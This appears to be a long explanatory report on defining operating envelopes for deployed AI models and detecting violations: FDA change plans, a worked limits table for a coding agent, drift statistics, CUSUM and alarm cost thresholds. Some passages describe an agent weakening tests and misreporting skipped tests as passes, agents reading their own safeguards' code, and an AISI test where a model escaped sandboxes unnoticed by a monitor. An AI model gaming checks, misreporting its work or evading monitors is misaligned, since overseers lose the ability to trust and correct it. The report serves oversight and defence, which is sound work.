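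AI developers can copy this structure more easily than the numbers. The first limits for an AI model will rest largely on judgement, because developers can't calculate the effects of a given error rate the way reactor engineers can calculate the effects of a given pressure. For example, nobody can calculate how much more harm a coding agent will do if 3% of its changes are faulty instead of 2%.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

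Approving each change to an AI assistant separately is impractical. A reactor changes slowly, but a company may edit its assistant's prompt every week and get a new model from its vendor every few months.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a plan for future changes to that device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that complies with the law.

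The first part of the plan describes the specific changes, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. In the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the second part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some modifications still require a new submission.

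Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of moles. Its plan might allow retraining on more images from the same type of camera, provided the new version still finds at least 94% of melanomas in a fixed test set and does no worse for any skin tone. A version that also diagnoses eczema would need a new application.

This works because the device has a defined medical purpose, so the manufacturer can describe a change before making it. Nobody can describe in advance everything that will differ in a new general-purpose model. A deployer could instead approve any version that passes certain tests, but this approach covers only what the tests measure. For example, OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update did not measure flattery.

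Deployers can still use advance approval for small changes, such as edits to a coding agent's prompt or access to more code of the same kind. When they replace the underlying model, they should retest the agent's monitors as well as rerun the usual tests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that the agent's behaviour changes overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old model.

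### The parts of an envelope

An envelope for a general-purpose model can't list its inputs, but a deployer can write one around the things it controls or can measure.

**Permitted uses and users.** The hazards depend on who uses the model and for what. Logins show who the users are, but somebody usually has to read a sample of their requests to find out what they use it for.

The tools and permissions part of an envelope lists the systems the model can read, change or run. It is the easiest part to enforce because ordinary software can block an action without interpreting any text.

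A model can behave badly while doing a permitted task for a permitted user, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. Because a model's outputs vary, the limit is usually on how often the bad behaviour occurs in a sample of outputs, though a few acts are serious enough for the limit to be zero.

**Capability assumptions** work like the reactivity rule. A company may let an agent work near sensitive systems because it believes the agent couldn't break into them. If a new version could, the approval no longer holds, even if that version has never tried.

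**Safeguard performance.** A filter that worked at launch may stop working when the model or its users change. Staff can test it by planting requests or commands that it should catch.

**Health of the monitoring.** If the logs stop, the number of recorded violations drops to zero, and a dashboard may look better than ever.

Each part of an envelope needs a measure, a limit, a data source, an owner, a response and a deadline. "The agent must not make unsafe changes" has none of these. "At most 1% of sampled changes may weaken a test" has a measure and a limit, but it doesn't specify who reads the sample or what happens if the rate reaches 2%.

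The vendor of a general-purpose model can write only part of the model's operating envelope. It can test capabilities and safeguards, ban certain uses and review what its own monitoring finds. It can't set a sensible error rate for uses it doesn't know about, so its customers have to set those rates. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a general-purpose tool faces more demands than any single application built on it and should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though it is harder to assess.

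### A worked example

Suppose a payments company with 300 engineers rents a general-purpose model and runs it as a coding agent. Engineers give it tasks for the company's web application. It reads and edits code, runs commands in an isolated test environment, and proposes changes that an engineer must approve before they go live. The figures in this envelope are illustrative, and each limit should depend partly on how much harm a false trigger would do.

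| Part | Measure | Limit | Data source | Owner | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Tasks unrelated to the web application | At most 2% of 200 tasks | Weekly sample read by two engineers | Tools manager | Block that type of task | 2 working days |
| Permitted users | Sessions by people without the required training | None | Login records | Tools manager | Remove access and check the changes | 1 hour |
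| Tools and permissions | Attempts to reach live payment data | None | Network log | Security duty officer | End the session and cancel its credentials | 10 minutes |
| Tools and permissions | Temporary permissions more than 30 days old | At most 5 | Permissions register | Security lead | Cancel all of them | End of the day |
| Behaviour, serious act | Changes by the agent to live payment data | None | Database log | Security duty officer | Switch off the agent for everyone; only the chief technology officer can authorise a restart | 15 minutes |
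| Behaviour rate | Changes that delete or weaken a test so that faulty code passes | At most 1% of 300 changes | Sample every two weeks | Quality lead | Require a second reviewer for every change by the agent | Next working day |
| Capability assumption | Break-in exercises solved on a copy of the company's systems | At most 5 of 40 | Test of each new version and every quarter | Security lead | Keep the old version, or remove network access | Before launch, or 24 hours |
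| Safeguard performance | Planted dangerous commands that the filter blocks | At least 97 of 100 | Weekly drill | Security lead | Require an engineer to approve every command | 4 hours |
| Monitoring health | Time without complete session logs | At most 15 minutes | Signal from the logging system every minute | Duty engineer | Start no new sessions and hold all unlogged changes | 15 minutes |
| Qualitative trigger | Reasoned concern that the agent is doing something the approval didn't foresee, such as concealing its actions | One report | Any member of staff | Security duty officer | Pause the agent for that team and examine its sessions | 1 hour |
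| Default | A broken limit with no listed response, or a missed deadline | None | Duty log | Duty engineer | Restrict the agent to reading code, then switch it off if the problem remains | 1 hour, then 8 hours |

Suppose the logging system fails at 2:00 in the afternoon. At 2:15 the outage reaches the limit, and the duty engineer has until 2:30 to stop new sessions and hold any changes the agent made without a log. The agent may have done nothing wrong, and some engineers will lose its help for the afternoon, but otherwise it would be editing payment software while nobody could check what it did.

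The capability row can also restrict an agent that has never misbehaved. If the vendor releases a version that solves nine of the 40 break-in exercises, the company keeps the old version while it strengthens its network controls. If the vendor then retires the old version, the company can run the new one without network access. The security lead doesn't have to decide whether the new version would attack anything to make either choice.

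The qualitative trigger would apply if, for example, the agent reported that all tests passed and an engineer noticed in the log that it had skipped two. That might be a harmless error in a summary or an early sign of a more serious problem. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, so no numerical limit would catch it, but the duty officer can pause the agent for one team and read the sessions. The response is deliberately small because engineers will hesitate to report a suspicion if doing so shuts down the agent for all 300 of them.

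The safeguards also back one another up. If the command filter fails its drill, engineers approve commands by hand. If it fails during a holiday when no engineers are available, the company can't complete the listed response in time, so the default applies. This is similar to losing both sets of containment sprays.

The company also has to say when the countdown to each deadline starts. At a nuclear plant, it usually starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant has broken a limit. For the automatic measures in the table, it can start at the breach itself. For the samples, it starts when the owner gets the result, so an owner could delay a response by reading the sample late. The company can prevent this by setting a date for each sample and treating an overdue one as a broken limit.

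### Failures that no limit covers

Suppose the agent starts writing code so convoluted that only another AI model can maintain it. The numerical rows wouldn't detect this. The default row wouldn't help either, because it applies when a limit has no specified response, and here no limit has been set. The nuclear default has the same gap, so a catch-all clause is a weaker reply to this objection than it first appears.

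Human judgement covers more, since an engineer could report the convoluted code under the qualitative trigger, but people miss problems and sometimes don't report the ones they notice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists several ways this can happen. Staff get used to odd behaviour that was harmless before, or assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Some know what they should do but would face consequences for doing it. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may also confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. Naming an owner and keeping the first response easy to carry out help with some of this. Asking reviewers to read the code first might help with the rest.

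Scheduled reviews can turn what people notice into new limits. The nuclear regulation requires a limiting condition for anything that operating experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety, even if the original safety analysis didn't include it. The payments company could meet every quarter to review each incident and report, and ask which row should have caught it. After the first complaints about convoluted code, it might add a monthly exercise in which an engineer fixes one of the agent's changes without AI help. The exercise could catch the next such problem, though it would come too late to prevent the first.

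### Limits that people or models learn to satisfy

A manager whose team keeps breaking the 2% limit on unrelated tasks can get under it by classifying more tasks as related. Somebody outside the team should therefore approve any change to a definition or a limit. People can also abuse the time an envelope allows for repairs. The company could leave its command filter broken for months and rely on tired engineers to approve every command. The NRC says nuclear operators should not deliberately enter such periods for "operational convenience". An AI deployer could adopt the same rule and count how often each team uses a temporary response.

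Envelopes can also weaken without anyone trying to cheat. The same systems-safety paper describes teams that delete monitoring rules because they have never caught anything, let exceptions build up, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more and more changes. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they reduce control. The paper suggests tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the volume of changes relative to reviewers. The table's row on old permissions is one such measure. The paper infers this pattern from public documents and has no operating data to show how common it is.

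The agent may affect its own measurements. Coding agents inside AI companies can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, according to the public material the paper draws on. Staff and later agents also come to treat the code and tests these agents write as normal. If an agent writes lenient tests, its pass rate can rise while its work gets worse. The payments company should therefore keep its planted commands and break-in exercises where the agent can't read them, and have people write the tests for its most sensitive code.

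## How can an organisation tell that a model has left its envelope?

An organisation usually can't see directly that a model has left its envelope. If an assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, nobody can read them all, so the organisation has to infer violations from samples, automatic measurements and complaints. All of these fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so the organisation has to tell a real change from chance soon enough to act, and then decide whether the change does any harm.

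### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians call a model's input X and the correct answer, or label, Y. For example, X might be a photograph of a mole, and Y whether the mole is a melanoma. Statisticians name a shift after the part of the relationship between X and Y that changes.

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change, but P(Y | X) does not. A mole-checking app becomes popular with older people and receives more photographs of sun-damaged skin. A photograph with a given appearance is as likely to show a melanoma as before.
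- Label shift: the mix of correct answers P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y) does not. A cancer clinic adopts the app, and melanomas go from one photograph in 50 to one in five. They look the same as they always did.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. Pathologists redefine melanoma, so the correct answer for some photographs is now different.

Real shifts often combine more than one type. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic that makes a disease more common while a mutation alters its symptoms. None of the three terms covers a vendor's update to a hosted model, which can leave X and Y unchanged.

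### Comparing two batches of data

The simplest way to look for a shift in the data is to compare a recent batch with a reference batch from a time when the system worked well. A two-sample test gives the probability that two batches from the same source would differ at least as much as these do.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per item, such as the length of a message. For each length z, the analyst computes the share of messages in each batch that are no longer than z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

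Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose 60% of the reference messages have at most 50 words, only 45% of this week's do, and the gap is smaller at every other length. Then Z, the largest gap, is 0.15. With 1,000 messages in each batch, chance alone would produce a Z above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the messages have almost certainly become longer. With 100 in each batch, the 5% cutoff is about 0.19, so a Z of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

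Maximum mean discrepancy compares items that take many numbers to describe. For text, these numbers could be embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The analyst picks a similarity function κ that is near 1 for close items and near 0 for distant ones, and computes

MMD² = (average κ within the reference batch) + (average κ within the recent batch) − 2 × (average κ between the batches)

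If both batches come from the same source, items are on average as similar to those in the other batch as to those in their own, and the statistic is close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the analyst pools the batches, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many combinations of tests on images they had deliberately altered. The best approach was to run the images through a classifier trained on the original data and test its outputs instead of the raw pixels. This approach can miss a change in the images, because very different images can produce the same output.

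Lenders have long used a simpler measure, the population stability index. The analyst sorts items into groups and compares each group's share in the recent batch, pᵢ, with its share in the reference batch, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

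Suppose questions about configuring the clinical research software fall from 70% to 60% of an assistant's traffic, troubleshooting questions rise from 20% to 25%, and all other questions, including medical ones, rise from 10% to 15%. The index is 0.047, which counts as no change, even though the last category's share has grown by half.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the sample size or the number of groups, a criticism that the 2023 review repeats from earlier papers. With 10 groups and 100 items in each batch, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18, which falls to about 0.002 with 10,000 items in each batch. A company that uses the index should work out a cutoff for its own sample size.

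### Why a real shift may be harmless

All these measures detect differences, but a real difference may not matter. With a million conversations in each batch, a test will pick up a trivial change in message length. A company that tried to investigate every such alarm would soon give up.

It is hard to tell by looking at the data whether a change in it will harm a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted images. Some were blurry, some had a zigzag line across them, and in others the digit had moved. They counted a distortion as harmful if it raised the error rate by 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, moving the digit, consistently did so, though it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human reader.

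Harm can also occur without any shift in the inputs. For example, if the menus in the clinical software move, a test on the users' questions will not detect the change.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful by labelling only a few items. The analyst trains a second classifier to tell old items from new ones, takes the items it most confidently identifies as new, and has people label those. If the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. For an assistant, this would mean reading the least familiar conversations first. The method works only when the inputs have changed, so it would not help with the menus.

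### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

The payments company's envelope in the previous section allows its coding agent to weaken a test in at most 1% of 300 sampled changes. If the agent's true rate is a steady 0.5%, about 6.5% of samples will still break the limit by containing four or more changes that weaken a test. The company takes 26 samples a year, so the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is 1 − 0.935²⁶, or about 83%.

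The same thing happens if the company keeps adding to one growing sample and recalculates after each new item, because each recalculation is another chance for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard statistical bound set to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about as often as intended when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they checked it continuously on samples growing to 1,000 items, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%.

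One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. A company that accepts a 5% chance per year could give each of 52 weekly tests about 0.1%. This correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because tests on a growing sample share most of their data. The extra strictness delays the detection of real changes.

### CUSUM

A better approach is to accumulate evidence over time and raise an alarm when there is enough of it. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the theory. The analyst specifies how observations behave before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. Each observation xₙ then updates a score:

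Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]), with W₀ = 0

An observation raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers the score if it is less likely. The score can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the score W reaches a threshold b.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), a threshold of b gives an average run length of at least eᵇ, so an analyst who wants an average run length of at least γ can set b = ln γ.

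The average delay before CUSUM detects a real change is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁ ‖ f₀)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one observation raises the log-ratio after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up partway through a text, explains the formula intuitively. Each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln γ units before it may stop. For large γ, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

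### A worked example

Suppose a company has found that 0.1% of its assistant's conversations violate the envelope and wants to know if the rate doubles to 0.2%. It grades a random sample of conversations every day and accepts an average of one false alarm per 10 million graded conversations. The alarm threshold is then b = ln(10,000,000) ≈ 16.1.

Each violation raises the score by ln(0.002 / 0.001) ≈ 0.693, and each clean conversation lowers it by about 0.001. The score drifts towards zero at the old rate but rises by about 0.000387 per conversation at the new rate, so it takes about 16.1 / 0.000387 ≈ 42,000 conversations to reach the threshold. By then the company has seen about 84 violations, compared with the 42 it would have expected at the old rate.

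This assumes perfect grading, but the grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it catches every violation but also flags 1% of clean conversations, the share of flagged conversations rises only from 1.099% to 1.198% when the true rate doubles. Because this relative change is much smaller, the delay grows to about 368,000 conversations. If the grader instead misses a fifth of violations but never flags a clean conversation, the delay is only about 52,000 conversations.

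| Grader | Delay in conversations | At 2,000 graded per day | At 50,000 graded per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 42,000 | 21 days | 20 hours |
| Misses 20% of violations | 52,000 | 26 days | 1 day |
| Flags 1% of clean conversations | 368,000 | 184 days | 7.4 days |

When violations are rare, a few false flags delay detection far more than many missed violations do. At the old rate, even a grader that is right 99% of the time flags ten clean conversations for every violation it flags. But false flags are easy to remove. At 2,000 conversations a day, the grader flags about 22, and one person could read them all. If that person reliably rejects the clean ones, the delay falls from six months back to three weeks. At 50,000 conversations a day, a small team would be needed to read the roughly 550 flagged.

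Larger changes show up much sooner. If the violation rate jumps to 1%, the same monitor with a perfect grader raises an alarm after about 2,700 conversations, or a day and a half at the smaller volume. But the monitor may miss a small change for a very long time. At a rate of 0.14%, its score still drifts downward on average, because the company tuned it to detect a doubling.

An average run length of ten million conversations is nearly 14 years at 2,000 conversations a day, but only 200 days at 50,000. The larger company would have to set γ to 250 million to average one false alarm in 14 years. That raises the threshold only to 19.3 and the delay to 50,000 conversations, because both grow with the logarithm of γ. Whether the longer delay is worth it depends on how much harm a false trigger does.

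These figures depend on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that conversations are independent. One user with a working jailbreak can cause 24 violations in an afternoon, which is enough to reach the threshold if few other conversations enter the sample in between. To limit this, the company could count at most one violation per user per day. The second assumption is that the company knows the old rate. If it found 20 violations in 20,000 conversations before launch, its estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.15%. In that case the monitor would raise a false alarm every few hundred thousand conversations. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method that doesn't need exact rates before and after the change. When γ is large, its delay is as short as any method can achieve under those conditions.

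### Testing for harm directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a stated tolerance, instead of testing for a shift. The loss can be any bounded score, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

One method relies on confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the results after every observation and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one.

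The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points, and an acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. Before launch, measure the loss on labelled data and compute an upper confidence bound U on the model's normal risk.
3. In service, update a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk each time new labels arrive, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

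The two bounds split δ between them. The guarantee holds for any pattern of change in the data, including slow drift, as long as the observations are independent. It also makes the method slow to raise an alarm. With 1,000 labelled items, U was about 2.5 points above the measured risk in the paper's simulations. A model with a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points would therefore trigger an alarm only once the lower bound passed 17.5%. The delay shrinks as the harm grows, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

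When data drift, Lₜ bounds the running risk, which is the average since launch, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If a model has a 10% error rate for 300 days and then jumps to 20%, the running risk takes another 300 days to reach 15%. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. This procedure no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least 1/δ time steps before one occurs.

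### When few conversations have labels

This method needs people to supply correct answers. For a chat assistant, somebody must read the conversation and judge it. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks, the organisation may have to wait the full two weeks to learn whether the prediction was right.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many machine-made ones. An AI grader scores everything, people score a small part, and the difference between them on that part corrects the grader's bias:

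estimated risk = grader's average on unlabelled items + (people's average − grader's average on labelled items)

For example, if the grader finds violations in 6% of a large sample, while on a smaller sample it finds 5% and people find 3%, the estimate is 6% + (3% − 5%) = 4%. The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. A poor grader only makes it noisier, and the method then reduces the weight it gives to the grader's scores. (The simple formula above gives them full weight.)

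The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering exam-style questions. At each time step, the monitor received one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, they switched to harder questions, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, and a monitor that used only the human labels did so at around step 530. Better graders led to earlier alarms. In a comparison of five graders, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

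These gains are useful but modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments. A stricter setting would slow both methods down. Rare violations are a harder problem, because at a rate of 0.1%, 500 human labels would contain half a violation on average.

Other methods use no labels in service. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement between versions of a model, which should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on inputs where the model is likely to be wrong. They train a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers, so that they can draw many slightly different versions of it. On ordinary data, they record the highest share of items on which any one version disagrees with the main model, and repeat this many times to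 learn the normal range. In service, they compute the same figure for each new batch and flag the model if it lies in the top 10% of the normal range.

Results varied widely between datasets. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the method detected the harmful shift 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. On heart disease records from new hospitals, it detected the shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and results differed greatly between repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise as a shortcoming. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models while the system is in service.

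The researchers also trained a model on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and ran it on each later half-year. Its accuracy barely fell, and the monitor correctly raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, accuracy fell, and the monitor detected the drop.

Methods that don't use labels depend on assumptions that a company can't easily check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' image tests, a monitor of this type never raised an alarm even though the risk had passed the limit. A method that uses only the inputs and the model also can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs and the model don't. A company that expects such changes has to keep paying people to check some of the model's answers.

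### Checking whether a hosted model has changed

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists what customers may notice when a vendor updates a hosted model: lower accuracy, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output in a format their software can no longer read. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 reported changes in its coding style and how it followed instructions, though OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses this case as its standard example of a silent change and estimates that such changes take between a day and several weeks to detect. Counting error messages doesn't help, because the service keeps returning answers. The paper recommends tracking the length of outputs, their similarity to earlier ones, and task-specific measures of quality.

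The most direct check is to send the same prompts on a schedule and compare the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal version, which sends the single letter "x" and requests one token (a word fragment) in reply. The test uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some vendors return with the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages each token's log probability over several replies from each of two periods and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

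On 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models, the method using the letter "x" separated changed from unchanged models with a score of 0.915, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Rerunning 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts scored 0.670. The method's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14 with the letter "x", $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text comparison.

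Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a vendor serves a particular model) from 10 vendors hourly for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes. At one vendor, Fireworks, they estimated about two changes per endpoint per year. Nobody outside the vendors can confirm which of the suspected changes were real, or whether they affected anyone. Both new graphics chips and new weights can alter the probabilities.

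The check is therefore best used to trigger a proper test. If it raises an alarm, the company reruns the envelope's own tests that day instead of waiting for the weekly sample. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned the probabilities the check needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the case where a customer sees only the text of the answers.

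Fixed prompts that test behaviour, such as 200 disguised medical questions sent every week, are more expensive and more informative. Because the questions don't change, a change in the refusal rate must come from the system or from chance. But fixed prompts can't show that users have started asking for something new. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

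### Watching real traffic

Graded samples of real conversations cover what users actually do. The sample should be random within each important group, such as each language, so that a problem in a small group still shows. People should regrade some of the conversations the grader passed as well as some it flagged, because otherwise the organisation won't know how many violations the grader misses.

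Many systems already run a safety classifier on every request, so an organisation can track the share of requests it flags without running anything new. This flag rate can change within minutes of an attack starting, but it is ambiguous. It may rise because more people are attempting something forbidden and failing, which is not a violation by the model, or fall because attackers have found wording the classifier doesn't recognise. The rate is easier to interpret alongside the results of planted requests. If the classifier still catches 97 of 100 planted attacks while the flag rate doubles, users have probably changed. If it catches only 80, the safeguard has weakened, whatever the flag rate is. New kinds of attack would escape both measures until somebody adds them to the planted set.

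User reports are slow and incomplete, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the regressions in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that the company's evaluations missed. A company can track the number of reports per 1,000 conversations with a CUSUM, like any other rate. It should also have someone read the reports, since five customers' reports of the same new fault are better evidence than a small rise in the total.

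Agents need faster monitoring than a graded sample provides. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when an agent makes a mistake or attempts something unauthorised. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning.

A monitor's error rate appears to depend on the model it watches, so fewer alarms after a change of model don't prove that the new model behaves better. AISI tested a monitor that read only the models' actions as they tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2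 refused to try. The monitor did, however, catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm on graded traffic could mean that the model, the users or the grader has changed. A company can tell which if it keeps a few hundred old conversations and their grades. It first has the grader score the old conversations again. If the scores differ by more than they normally do between runs, the grader has changed, and the alarm may be false. It then sends the old requests to the current system. If the new answers get worse grades, something in the deployed system has changed, such as the weights, the system prompt or a tool. If neither check shows a change, the most likely explanation is that users are asking for different things. Neither check detects answers that have gone out of date, so a person also has to compare some answers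 with the current facts.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews recent methods for detecting harmful shifts, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues, and criticises them because none connects a detection to an operational response. The company has to specify that response in its envelope. For example, the quality lead might have one working day to run these checks, and if they don't explain the alarm, the assistant would stop giving free-text answers until somebody can explain it.

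## Where should thresholds sit, and what does a false trigger cost?

An alarm rarely proves a violation, so a company has to decide how probable a violation must be before it withdraws the model. This threshold depends on two costs. C_false is the cost of withdrawing a model that is within its envelope. C_miss is how much more it costs to keep the model in service than to withdraw it when the violation is real.

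Let p be the probability that the violation is real. Withdrawing the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it running has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Withdrawal is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

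The payments company's 300 engineers use a coding agent that saves each of them four hours a week, worth $100 an hour, so switching it off for a week costs $120,000 (all figures are invented). The agent may have started weakening tests, and if it has, the faulty code this lets through would cost $400,000 over the week. The company loses the $120,000 of service even when the alarm is true, so a correct withdrawal saves only $280,000. That saving is C_miss, which makes the threshold 120,000 / (120,000 + 280,000) = 30%. Setting C_miss at the full $400,000 would ignore the lost service and put the threshold too low, at 23%.

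Elkan found the same mistake in the cost table of a public dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigned a lower cost to refusing applicants who would have defaulted than to refusing those who would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases.

Many costs are hard to express in dollars, but a company can infer how they compare from the probability at which its managers would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes how medical researchers do this. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. A company could ask its managers how probable a real problem would have to be before they switched the agent off. If one answers 5% and another 50%, the first considers a miss 19 times as bad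 as a false trigger and the second considers them equally bad, a disagreement they should settle before launch.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a real violation in any given week is 1%. The monitor catches 90% of real violations and also raises an alarm in 5% of the weeks without one. In 1,000 weeks there will be about 10 real violations, of which the monitor catches nine, and about 50 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

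(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

After a single alarm, the odds are 5.5 to 1 against a real violation, so withdrawing the agent is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false trigger. At the payments company, a miss costs 2.3 times as much, so a single alarm does not justify switching the agent off.

People often expect a much higher figure because they consider how good the monitor is but forget how rare violations are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that the same rarity limits systems that look for hackers in computer networks, where almost all activity is innocent. Under the assumptions in an earlier version, Axelsson (1999), such a system needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 before an alarm is good evidence of an attack.

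The payments company would likewise gain little from a more sensitive monitor. If the monitor caught every violation, the probability that an alarm indicated a real violation would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 90% of violations but its false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, that probability would rise to 48%.

The base rate also changes. In the week after the vendor replaces the underlying model, the chance of a real violation might be 10% instead of 1%, and the same alarm would then mean a 67% chance of a violation. A company could therefore set a stricter trigger for the weeks after an update.

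### Checking a second time

After the first alarm, the payments company can run another check. If this check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, a second alarm raises the probability to

(0.01 × 0.90²) / (0.01 × 0.90² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 77%

Withdrawal is now the better choice even if a miss does only a third as much harm as a false trigger. If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%.

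Requiring both alarms also makes false triggers much rarer, raising the average run length from 20 weeks to 400. But the company catches 81% of violations instead of 90%, and it catches them later.

The checks are often not independent. Suppose the first alarm came from a language model grader that misclassifies a new test format as a weakened test. If the company runs the same grader again on the same changes, it will probably repeat the error, and the probability of a violation will stay near 15% no matter how many times the grader raises the alarm. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms mean only a 25% chance of a violation, which is below the company's 30% threshold. An engineer who reads a fresh sample is a much better second check than another run of the grader.

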